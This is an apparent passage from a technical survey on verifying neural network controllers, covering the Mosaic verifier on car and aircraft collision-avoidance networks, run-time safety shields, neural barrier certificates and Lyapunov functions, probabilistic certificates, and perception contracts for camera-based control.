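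The fourth step is feasible because the problem given to the solver does not include the network. The unknowns in that problem are the network's inputs, and the car controller has only two. Within the chosen ranges, and assuming exact arithmetic, Mosaic reports a violation if and only if one exists.

The tiles save a great deal of repeated work. For one of the aircraft networks described below, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while a tool that listed every combination of linear conditions would have up to 39 trillion to check.

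For the car, Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 ReLU units. Using Mosaic, they found that it chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and a simulation started in one of these unsafe regions ended in a crash. They then trained it for two more rounds, starting about 13% of the runs inside the unsafe regions. The resulting network was safe except at gaps of up to 8 cm, where an emergency brake can take over. The proof took 124 seconds and covered gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction.

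They also gave the problem to tools that analyse the closed loop over a limited time span. On 0.009% of the same states, NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no conclusion. Those tools also had to work out the car's motion, which the envelope's proof had already dealt with. Six general-purpose solvers given the whole network failed too. Three hit a 12-hour limit, and the other three stopped without an answer. The car is not realistic, though, because its braking and acceleration limits were both 100, which is about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

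### Aircraft collision avoidance

The main test used networks that other researchers had built for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. These networks give vertical advice, such as "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute", whereas the ACAS Xu networks that Bak and Tran studied command turns. A near collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. There is one network for each piece of advice the pilot may already be following, and each has six layers of 45 ReLU units.

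Jeannin and colleagues had earlier proved an envelope for this problem in dL, so Teuber and colleagues reused that envelope and its invariant. They considered cases where the other aircraft flies level, is at most 8,000 feet above or below, and is 6 to 40 seconds from closest approach.

| Advice already in force | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None |
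| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

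The long times for the unsafe networks include listing every unsafe region. Finding the first one took between 2 and 83 minutes. The number of regions is a poor measure of danger, because a region is a piece of the input space on which the network is linear, and it may be tiny.

In one counterexample, the pilot is already following advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network reverses the advice to a descent of 1,500 feet per minute or more, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The near collision was avoidable because the encounter starts inside the invariant, where the envelope always has a safe option. In another counterexample, the pilot is descending at 2,500 feet per minute and the network repeats that advice, so not all the failures are reversals.

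The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's fourth step, because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms. Like Jeannin and colleagues' proof, both positive results leave out the network's option of giving no advice. They also assume that the pilot responds with at least a set acceleration. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks.

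### The airship that never crashed in testing

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. The envelope came from earlier work that modeled the wind as an opponent choosing the worst gusts it could produce. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew 30,000 steps without a crash. The researchers expected a safety proof to succeed, at least nearly everywhere.

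Mosaic found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulations had used uniformly random wind, which almost never produces the particular sequence of gusts needed for a crash. The search took 4.1 hours and confirmed concrete violations in 72 regions. The solver had only four seconds per check, so some of the other flagged regions may be harmless.

How much this matters depends on the wind. If gusts are independent and uniformly random, the network may work for years without trouble. But the steady winds and repeated gusts near a building or a ridge are not independent, and the flight test gave no information about them.

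### The same formula at run time

A computer can evaluate the monitor formula while the system runs, because the formula depends only on the current state and the proposed action. A shield is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that are not allowed. If the offline query has no solution, the shield would never replace an action as long as the state stays inside the invariant and the chosen ranges.

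Mitsch and Platzer explain why the shield has to check the action and not just the state. If it waited until the safety property failed, the crash would already have happened. Waiting until the invariant fails is also too late, because the proof doesn't cover any action taken outside the invariant. In the car example, a gap of 9.5 m at 10 m/s is inside the invariant, but accelerating at 2 m/s² would take the car out of it by the next decision. The monitor formula rejects the acceleration while full braking can still prevent a crash.

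These formulas are short. The formula for a cruise-control system had 78 arithmetic and logical operators, and the one for a speed-limit controller had 163. The prover KeYmaera X took under 24 seconds to derive each of the four formulas tested and prove it correct.

A controller monitor of this kind relies on the physics matching the model, so Mitsch and Platzer add two more checks. A model monitor tests whether the differential equations could have produced the change between the last two measured states. A prediction monitor tests whether the chosen action would remain safe if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount before the next check.

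In one simulation, a water tank had to be kept from overflowing, with a control decision every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller commanded more inflow than the tank had room for, so the controller monitor rejected the command and drained the tank instead. From 12 seconds on, some extra water flowed in that the model didn't include. The commanded flow was within the limits, so the controller monitor accepted it, but at 14 seconds the model monitor detected the mismatch and the fallback took over. The tank stayed safe because the extra flow was small. The prediction monitor is meant to guarantee safety under such deviations in advance, which is possible only if the deviation has a known limit.

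### What to do when the shield says no

When a shield blocks the network's action, it needs a fallback action, and that fallback needs its own safety proof. A car can brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that is safe from every state in which the shield might use it.

In the Simplex architecture, which the earlier design with barrier certificates used, a simple verified baseline controller takes over when a decision module detects danger. Both the baseline and the decision module have to be trusted. In the version by Mehmood et al. (2021), the baseline does not have to be trusted. It supplies a sequence of commands, and the decision module checks at run time that following the sequence would be safe and keeps a checked sequence in reserve. This replaces verifying the baseline once, for all states, with a smaller check that the computer must repeat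 at every decision.

Handing control back to the network is a separate problem. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the baseline keeps control forever after a single switch. One doubtful command early in a trip would then leave the car with its most cautious controller until the end. Their design is meant to keep the safety guarantee while losing less performance. A shield that checks each action separately avoids this problem, because rejecting one action does not stop the network from proposing the next.

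Shields can also protect a system while it is still learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer introduce Justified Speculative Control, which lets the learner experiment freely among the actions that the controller monitor allows. They proved that this keeps the system safe during and after training, whatever the learning algorithm, as long as the model matches reality.

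When the model monitor reports a mismatch, Fulton and Platzer's method does the opposite of ModelPlex and lets the learner try any action, because the list of allowed actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong. But a wrong model doesn't make every action equally risky, and braking is probably still a better guess than an untrained network's choice. Fulton and Platzer also tried a more cautious version, which makes the distance from the model's predictions part of the reward, so the learner tries to return to states the model describes. In preliminary experiments on a simple car-following task, this reduced the number of unsafe states.

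### Proof beforehand or enforcement during the run

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units. A shield has no such limit because it treats the network as a black box. For the same reason, only the shield can be used when a supplier keeps the weights secret. If the network is retrained, the proof has to be run again, but the shield doesn't have to change.

The extra computation happens at run time instead. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured it on a simulated agent that moves around obstacles in two dimensions. The five best networks, all of which have unsafe inputs, had no collisions in 100 trials each. In longer runs without a shield, between 0.2% and 0.6% of cases ended in collision. The shield prevented all collisions but made the computation take 31 to 40 times as long, even though it changed only 5% to 11% of the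 actions. This shield contained 1,000 formulas in a temporal logic, so it needed much more computation than a ModelPlex monitor.

The paper's remedy is to use both methods. Before deployment, a sampling tool divides the input space into regions that look safe and regions that don't, and the verifier Marabou then tries to prove that the safe-looking regions are safe. The shield runs only where there is no proof. For one network this can leave some 60,000 unproven regions, and looking up the current state in such a list would itself be slow, so the method merges neighbouring regions. The merged regions may include some safe states, which leads to unnecessary checks but no missed ones.

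The shield then ran for 29% to 45% of decisions, and the slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. Verification took about two hours per network. On a second task, which used a robot without a map, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6. For that task, the researchers skipped Marabou to save time and relied on the sampling, so the robot's safety in the unshielded regions is only probable. Mosaic's list of unsafe regions could also identify where a shield is needed, as with the car that needs its emergency brake only at gaps of up to 8 cm.

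A shield also has to fit its surroundings, which may change. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. The method computes one shield per possible obstacle in advance and combines the relevant ones while the robot is moving. Keeping only the actions that all the relevant shields allow can leave the robot with no action. In a narrow passage, for example, the shield for one obstacle may allow only a left turn and the shield for another only a right turn. The algorithm removes such dead ends, then keeps removing states that can no longer avoid the removed ones, until there are no more to remove.

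The robot could also round a corner into a state that the new shield can't handle. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything out of sensor range as unsafe, and the robot keeps its old shield until a new one covers its current position. In their experiments, the advance computation took minutes and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Updating was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a slow robot but not for a car.

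### Does a shield make the system perform worse?

A shield replaces the network's choice with an action that is safe but may be far from the best one. To make as few replacements as possible, Corsi and colleagues' shield steps in only if some disturbance could otherwise push the system to a state where safety is no longer certain. This depends on having the most permissive envelope, because a shield with a more cautious one would often overrule a good network.

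In recent experiments in simple simulated worlds, shields raised an agent's reward in some cases and lowered it in others. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a slippery cliff without sliding into lava. Agents trained with a shield earned high rewards early because they didn't have to learn about the danger by falling in. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's reward dropped when its shield changed during training, then recovered as the agent adapted. The shield also lowered the agent's reward in tasks where taking risks leads to higher rewards.

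Both of these shields limit the probability of an accident but do not rule it out, because the environments are random and the second shield also has to learn the probabilities from experience. Much of the work from 2026 similarly replaces the proved envelope with one estimated from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) estimates an invariant set from observed transitions and uses it as a shield around any learning algorithm. It enlarges the set with one batch of data and certifies it with another, since a set would look safer than it is on the data used to choose it.

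*RECREG* (2026) learns the fallback as well. It trains one network to do the task and another to be as safe as possible, and allows an action if the second network could still avoid a violation afterwards with high enough probability. The guarantee holds if this assessment is correct. Early in training, the safety network has learned little, so the assessment may be wrong and the shield may allow unsafe actions.

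*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) keeps a backup controller with an invariant set and learns only the physics. Its shield allows an action if the backup controller could very probably bring the system back into that set. The theorem bounds the chance of failure during a run by the sum of the chances at each step. If the chance at each step is at most 1 in 100,000, a run of 1,000 steps has at most a 1% chance of failing, but after 100,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

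## Can the invariant itself be a neural network?

The start, step and safety conditions apply to any set of states, however complicated its shape, so a neural network can define the invariant. The network h maps each state to a number, and the invariant is the set of states with h ≤ 0, as for any other barrier certificate. Researchers call such a network a neural certificate. With a neural certificate, nobody has to choose the invariant's shape in advance, as they would with a box or a polynomial of fixed degree. Song and colleagues' method for fixed controllers was already close to this, because a trained network determined which curved region became the box.

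### Turning the conditions into a loss

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its job. The conditions on a barrier certificate h translate directly into a loss. A start state x with h(x) > 0 adds h(x) to the loss. An unsafe state adds the amount by which h(x) falls short of a small positive margin. A state with h(x) ≤ 0 whose successor x′ has h(x′) > 0 adds h(x′). If the loss is zero on a set of samples, the network meets the conditions at those samples.

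Training examines only finitely many states, so the rest need a separate check. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the usual method, a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains the network on sampled states, and the verifier, often an SMT solver, searches the whole state space for a state that violates the invariant's conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists or when time runs out. This method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) and was originally used to fill in the missing parts of programs.

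### A small certificate by hand

Let the state be a single number x, and let each step replace x with −0.8x. The system starts somewhere between 0 and 1, and the unsafe states are those with x ≤ −2.5 or x ≥ 2.5. Take a network with two ReLU units,

h(x) = ½·ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(−x) − 1,

in which we train only the weight w. With w = 1, h is at most 0 when x is between −1 and 2. Suppose the learner has five samples.

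| x | h(x) | Next state x′ | h(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2.4 | 1.4 |

The start samples, 0 and 1, have negative values, and the unsafe samples, −3 and 3, have positive ones. Every sample with h(x) ≤ 0 has a successor with h(x′) ≤ 0, so the loss is zero. But the candidate is not inductive. At x = 2, h is 0, the next state is −1.6, and h(−1.6) = 0.6. Every x above 1.25 and up to 2 likewise has h(x) ≤ 0 and h(x′) > 0, and no sample lies in that range. The system never reaches these states, so x = 2 is a counterexample to induction but not a bug.

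To repair the candidate, we add x = 2 to the samples. It contributes h(−1.6) = 1.6w − 1 to the loss, which is 0.6 when w = 1 and rises by 1.6 for each unit of w. A training step of size 0.25 therefore lowers w by 0.4, to 0.6. The invariant is now −5/3 ≤ x ≤ 2, and the final check has to cover all of it:

- If x is between 0 and 2, then x′ = −0.8x is at most 0, and h(x′) = 0.6 · 0.8x − 1 = 0.48x − 1, which is at most −0.04.
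- If x is between −5/3 and 0, then x′ = −0.8x is at least 0, and h(x′) = −0.4x − 1, which is at most −1/3.

The start and safety conditions also hold, since h is at most −0.5 on the start states and at least 0.25 on the unsafe ones. Two cases were enough because each one fixes which ReLU unit is on.

A denser set of samples would have caught this violation, but samples can rule out violations between them only if we also know a limit on how fast the functions change. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that the number of grid points required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each axis needs 100 points, two variables need 10,000 and six need a trillion.

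Another option is to compute the loss over whole regions. In the example, if x is between 0 and 2, then x′ is between −1.6 and 0, so h(x′) is at most 1.6w − 1. That bound is 0.6 for w = 1 and −0.04 for w = 0.6. Once such bounds cover every state, a loss of zero is a proof. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train certificates for continuous systems this way, with no separate verification step. They require h to fall wherever h = 0. Which states these are depends on the weights, so in every training round they split the state space again and discard the pieces where h is certainly not 0. However, if the bounds are loose, the loss can stay above zero even for a valid certificate.

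### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers often want a system to be stable, meaning that it settles at a resting point. They can prove this with a Lyapunov function, a function V that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fixed percentage in every step. In the example above, V(x) = |x| works, since each step multiplies it by 0.8. This V is also a small neural network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The states with V below any given level ρ form an invariant, so a Lyapunov function can also prove safety if, for some ρ, this set contains all the start states and no unsafe ones.

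Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN check conditions over a box, but the set V < ρ usually has curved edges. In their tutorial on that verifier, Li and colleagues therefore require that, for every state x in a surrounding box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls by the required percentage and the next state is still in the box. Without the requirement on the next state, a run could jump out of the box to an unchecked state even though V had fallen. Requiring V to fall everywhere in the box would be simpler, but that test often fails even when a valid certificate exists.

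Fossil, a 2021 tool that Abate helped develop, uses the learner–verifier loop to find barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions for systems whose equations are known. Its successor, Fossil 2.0, also handles combined requirements, such as reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

A fixed controller may have no certificate that the verifier can handle. If we train the controller and the certificate together, the controller can change until the verifier can prove the certificate valid.

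Abate distinguishes joint training from an older approach in control theory, in which a control barrier or control Lyapunov function proves only that each state has some suitable action. The software must then solve an optimisation problem at run time to find that action. Joint training produces both a controller and a certificate for that controller.

CEGIS can train the two together, but Li and colleagues report that it typically needs carefully designed initial weights and that the resulting networks can be hard to verify. They recommend certified training, in which the verifier's bounds form part of the loss. The bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so training can adjust the weights to improve them. The method keeps a list of boxes that together cover the state space. If training can't bring the bound on some box above zero, the method cuts the box in two and continues with the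 halves. Counterexamples can still contribute to the loss. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training gave a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained with CEGIS.

The problem has since become a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with a quadrotor controller and a Lyapunov function produced by certified training. Each task covers the states in a randomly chosen ring, c₁ < V < c₂. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof therefore covers only the approximation, and extending it to the real equations would require a separate argument about the error.

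### One network as invariant and ranking function

Hardware engineers check chip designs with finitely many states, but far too many to list. The specifications often combine safety with liveness, the claim that something eventually happens. A liveness proof needs a ranking function, a quantity that cannot fall forever, like the one Floyd used to prove termination. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (2025), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues trained a single network to be both the invariant and the ranking function.

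The example is a counter c that starts at 0, goes up by 1 on every clock tick and returns to 0 after 63. A signal a is on while c is below 60, and a signal b is on when c is 60. The specification requires b to come on eventually and a to stay on until then. To check this, the method adds a variable that is "waiting" until b comes on and "done" afterwards, or "failed" if a goes off before b comes on. The specification is false if, in some run, the variable becomes "failed" or stays "waiting" forever.

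The network V assigns an integer to each combination of c and this variable. It has to meet two conditions for some threshold κ:

1. V is at most κ in every start state.
2. From any state with V ≤ κ, a step never raises V, and it lowers V by at least 1 if the system is waiting or has failed.

The states with V ≤ κ then form an inductive invariant. Since the hardware has finitely many states, V takes finitely many values and can't keep falling. So no run can wait forever, and no run can fail, because a failed run stays failed.

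For the counter, κ = 61 works if V is 61 − c while the system waits with c up to 60, and 100 while it waits with larger c. V is 0 after "done" and 100 after "failed". It starts at 61 and falls by 1 on each tick until it is 1 at c = 60. Then b comes on and V drops to 0. V is 100 for larger c because a system still waiting at c = 61 would fail on the next step, so the invariant has to exclude that state. No linear function of c can both fall as c grows and exclude the largest values of c. The network can, because one of its two branches computes several linear functions and the other uses on/off units to select which of them to add up.

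Giacobbe and colleagues train the network with a solver for linear constraints over integers instead of gradient descent. The solver finds weights that satisfy both conditions exactly on every example collected so far. An SMT solver then searches all hardware states for a violation, which becomes a new example. The method starts with no examples and a linear function, and it adds units when no weights fit the examples. Linear functions alone solved 48% of the tasks, compared with 87% for the full method.

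They tested it on 634 tasks derived from 11 designs, with five hours per task, against three model checkers that had won recent hardware verification competitions.

| Property | Tasks | Neural method | ABC | nuXmv | rIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 206 | 190 | 206 | 206 | 196 |
| Liveness only | 219 | 192 | 78 | 180 | 110 |
| Safety and liveness | 209 | 172 | 96 | 154 | 129 |

The neural invariant had no advantage for safety alone. ABC and nuXmv solved every task, while the neural method failed to solve 16 of the 20 tasks on one design. The neural method's gains came on properties that also need a ranking function. On the combined tasks, it was faster than the best of the other tools 61% of the time, and at least 100 times as fast 43% of the time. All the other tools ran out of time on 18% of them.

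The designs are at textbook level, and many tasks are variants of the same design, so the totals may overstate how widely the method works. The method cannot yet handle the arrays or procedure calls that ordinary software uses. Some failures came from the solver that picks the weights. Replacing it with Z3 raised the share of solved tasks from 87% to 96%, although the original solver was about seven times faster on the tasks it solved.

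### Certificates for random systems

Suppose x starts at 0, and each step raises it by 1 with probability 1/3 and lowers it by 1 with probability 2/3. States with x ≥ 10 are unsafe. No invariant can exclude them, because ten rises in a row are unlikely but possible. We can still bound the probability of ever reaching them.

Let V(x) = 2ˣ. A rise doubles V and a fall halves it, so its average value after a step is ⅓ · 2V + ⅔ · ½V = V. V is 1 at the start and at least 1,024 in every unsafe state. Suppose we stop each run if it reaches an unsafe state, and let p be the probability that this happens. The average of V is then at least 1,024p. It is also at most 1, because no step increases the average, so p is at most 1/1,024.

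A supermartingale is a function whose average never rises along a run. The bound holds for runs of any length, whereas the recovery-based shield in the previous section added up the chance of failure at each step, so its bound became useless for long runs. But the certificate depends on the assumed probabilities. If rises and falls were equally likely, the average of V would grow by 25% per step, and x would be certain to reach 10.

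The same idea can show that a system reaches a goal, if V must also fall on average by some minimum amount until the system gets there. *Reach-avoid* certificates prove both that the system reaches its goal and that it avoids the unsafe region on the way. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural certificates for continuous systems with random disturbances, which guarantee this with probability at least 1 − 1/β, or 99% for β = 100. The method can also train the controller, using the certificate's conditions to guide the changes. *VeRecycle* (2025) reports that such certificates are hard to construct by hand for nonlinear systems or neural controllers, and that the state of the art is to train a network with the help of counterexamples.

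### How large can the systems be?

Checking the certificate is usually the bottleneck. Henzinger and colleagues measured this by using a recent verifier, SEEV, to check neural barrier certificates of four sizes for a satellite approaching another in orbit. The state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
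| 2 | 8 | Valid | 50 s |
| 4 | 8 | Valid | 253 s |
| 8 | 16 | None | Over 2 hours |
| 16 | 16 | Invalid | 6 s |

The largest network took the least time to check because a single violation is enough to reject a network, whereas a proof has to cover the whole boundary of the invariant. Only the networks with 16 and 32 units passed.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certify far larger systems, but only monotone ones, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable of the next state. Traffic on a road network can behave this way, since more cars now never mean fewer cars later. The unsafe set must also be closed upwards, meaning that if a state is unsafe, so is every larger one.

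For these systems, checking is easy if the certificate h also never decreases as the state grows. Suppose a box of states has smallest corner l and largest corner u, and let f(u) be the state that follows u. The step condition holds throughout the box if h(l) being within the invariant's threshold implies that h(f(u)) is too, because every state x in the box has h(x) ≥ h(l) and f(x) ≤ f(u). A simulator can compute f(u), so the check doesn't require the system's equations.

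The method certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, based on a power-grid model, in 787 seconds with 13,666 simulator queries. A traffic model with 1,000 variables took 542 seconds and used k-induction with k = 50,000. A counterexample-guided method that Alavi and colleagues tested for comparison solved a two-variable population model in 47.5 seconds but found nothing within 12 hours for three or more variables.

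These figures are weaker evidence about neural certificates in general than their size suggests. The start set in the traffic and oscillator problems is a box with one largest state. By monotonicity, the run from that state under the largest inputs stays above every other run, so a single simulation shows whether the system is safe for any given number of steps. If that run reaches a state no larger than the one before, it never rises again, so a system that has been safe up to that point stays safe forever. In the control problems, the smallest input is always the safest. A car that brakes harder as the gap closes lacks this structure, because a more dangerous state leads to a lower speed. Alavi and colleagues note that any system fits inside a larger monotone one, but the larger system may have runs that the original lacks, so the proof can fail even when the original is safe.

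### Guarantees from samples

Without such structure, a full proof needs equations for the system and a verifier that can handle them. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) use neither in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*. They train a certificate on runs recorded from randomly chosen start states, then bound the probability that the certificate's conditions fail on a new run drawn in the same way.

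The algorithm keeps a subset of the recorded runs that would have produced the same network if it had trained on them alone. The smaller this subset is, the lower the bound, because the other runs act as a test that the certificate passed. In the experiments below, each certificate came from 1,000 recorded runs of limited length, and the bound holds with 99.999% confidence.

We can also skip the certificate and get a simpler guarantee by counting how many of the same runs entered the unsafe region. If all 1,000 runs were safe, the failure rate is very probably below about 1.1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failure would be about 1 in 100,000. The table compares the two guarantees.

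| System | Bound with a certificate | Time | Bound from counting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, all runs safe | 4.4% | 7,490 s | 1.1% | 6 s |
| Eight variables, all runs safe | 1.9% | 0.3 s | 1.1% | 2.3 s |
| Two variables, some runs unsafe | 38.7% | 32,360 s | 3.8% | 4.4 s |

Counting gave the better bound every time, and on the two-variable systems it was also over a thousand times faster. In the last row, the failure rate measured on new runs was about 1.3%, and the certificate's bound was roughly 30 times that. Rickard and colleagues argue that the certificate is still worth having because it could later help to design a controller. Their experiments favour counting for someone who only wants to know whether a given system is safe.

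Neither method guarantees that every run is safe. A failure rate of 1% allows ten accidents in a thousand runs, and the bound no longer holds if the system starts in situations that were rare among the recorded runs. If we also know how fast the system's behaviour changes from one state to the next, samples can show with high confidence that every run is safe. An earlier method of this kind needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes for a motor with two state variables. Rickard and colleagues' method took 1,000 samples and less than a second to bound the risk at 1%. For a system with four variables, the earlier method would not have given a useful guarantee even with 10¹⁹ samples.

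### Checking the certificate at run time

A single run visits only a tiny part of the state space, so checking a certificate everywhere may be mostly wasted work. Henzinger and colleagues check it only around the states the system is about to visit. At each observation, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time. This requires limits on the controller's actions but no access to its internals. If the region touches the unsafe set, the monitor finds where the region crosses the boundary of the invariant and verifies the certificate's conditions there, one on/off pattern of the network's neurons at a time. If a condition fails, a fail-safe takes over.

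A check that begins at one observation must end before the next. Its verdict must remain valid until the following check has also ended, with enough time left for the fail-safe to act. The monitor therefore looks ahead by two observation intervals plus the time the fail-safe needs.

On the satellite, the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, while the controller acts every 100 milliseconds. This was also true for the certificate with eight layers of 16 units, which SEEV could not settle in two hours. In 323 runs from random start states, the monitor found violations of that certificate in 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead gives the fail-safe more time, but the monitor also checks more states that the system will never visit, so more of the warnings may be unnecessary.

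This method gives no assurance before launch. The satellite may complete its approach or abort halfway, and the mission needs a fail-safe that works wherever a warning comes. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may not act in time if the system is already close to leaving the invariant. The monitor also has the most patterns to check near the invariant's boundary, so it may be slowest when a quick answer matters most. The method still relies on a model of the physics, as a full proof does, but the model has to be accurate only for the next few seconds around the current state.

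## What can be proved when the learned component reads images or text?

The networks in the previous sections read the state directly, as a short list of numbers such as a gap and a speed. A car with a camera has to estimate those numbers from a picture. Write h(x, e) for the estimate that the camera and its network produce in state x under conditions e, such as the light and the weather. If g is the controller and f is the plant, one step is

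x′ = f(x, g(h(x, e))).

Engineers may know f, g and the network's weights, but they have no formula for the images a camera can produce in a given state. When the gap is 9 m, the picture may show a white van in fog or a motorcycle against a low sun. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, there is no established method for modelling this range of images mathematically. So nobody can write out the step condition in full. Text has the same problem, because there is no formula for a correct reading of an email.

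The assumption that the camera may report anything is certainly true, but it is too weak for a useful proof. It allows a reading of 100 m when the gap is 9 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, which would make the controller accelerate and break the invariant 2Bp > v². A useful proof needs a narrower assumption, which researchers can usually only test on data.

### Assuming a limit on the error

A perception contract is one such assumption. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that gives a set of possible readings M(x) for each state x. For a set R of safe states, it has to meet two conditions:

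- Conformance: in every state x in R, and under all the conditions considered, the actual reading h(x, e) is in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state x in R, any reading in M(x) leads the controller to an action that keeps the system in R.

Conformance and correctness together make R inductive. The contract serves as the bridge predicate, with conformance covering the network and correctness covering the environment. Correctness involves no images, so ordinary tools can prove it. Researchers test conformance on images whose true state they know.

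Suppose the car's estimate of the gap is off by at most 0.5 m, and it knows its closing speed exactly. At 10 m/s, it may accelerate only if the true gap is more than 9.68 m. A reading of 10 m isn't enough, because the true gap could be 9.5 m. The controller has to wait for a reading above 10.18 m. Braking is always allowed, so the invariant holds under this rule for any error up to 0.5 m. If fog hides the car ahead completely, the error exceeds 0.5 m and the proof no longer applies.

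The result can depend heavily on the limit set on the network's error. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimates its distance from the centreline and its heading from camera images, and a short formula turns these into a steering command. The researchers measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose limits that covered a given share of those errors. They then computed whether the aircraft could end up 10 m off the centreline within 20 seconds if an opponent chose the worst error within the limits at every moment.

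When the aircraft started on the centreline, it was safe with limits that covered 99.68% of the observed errors, but not 99.7%. About 3 in 1,000 test errors were too large for the proof. A single bad image might do no harm, since the opponent in the analysis keeps up the worst error for the whole 20 seconds, but the theorem does not cover a run that contains one. Other steering settings were safe at 99.7%, so the analysis also helps choose the controller.

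Miao and colleagues use contracts while the car is driving. The true state is unknown then, so they train a network to estimate the set of states that could have produced the current reading. The controller acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true state. In simulation, this correction prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 cruise-control scenarios where the original system had one, and made the drives 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to failures of conformance, so the untested part of the assumption mattered. An earlier version, in Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, landed a quadcopter safely where a controller without it failed.

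A single error limit for all states has to cover the worst of them. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) instead sets limits that vary with the state. It chooses them from a sample of past errors so that a new error will, with high probability, stay within its limit. The result holds only with that probability, as with the statistical certificates trained on recorded runs.

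Sometimes researchers can prove a limit on the error. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) builds the physics of image formation into the estimator and obtains certified error bounds. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) constructs a map from states to images that a verifier can bound. But geometric camera models don't extend to complex scenes, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024).

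### Training a network to replace the camera

For such scenes, a second network can learn to draw the images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), this generator takes the state and a few numbers, called latent variables, which stand for everything else that affects the picture. Connecting the generator to the controller gives one network that maps the state and the latent variables to an action. The usual verifiers and reachability tools can analyze this network.

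The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To check how well these match real ones, the 2021 study measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. A small distance is reassuring, but it doesn't account for weather or objects that never appeared in the training images.

Latent variables also make the proof harder. They have no physical meaning, so nobody knows their true range, and researchers set wide bounds to be cautious. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that the verifier then has to consider far more images than the system would ever see, so the reachable sets become very large. The paper uses a deterministic generator that has no latent variables.

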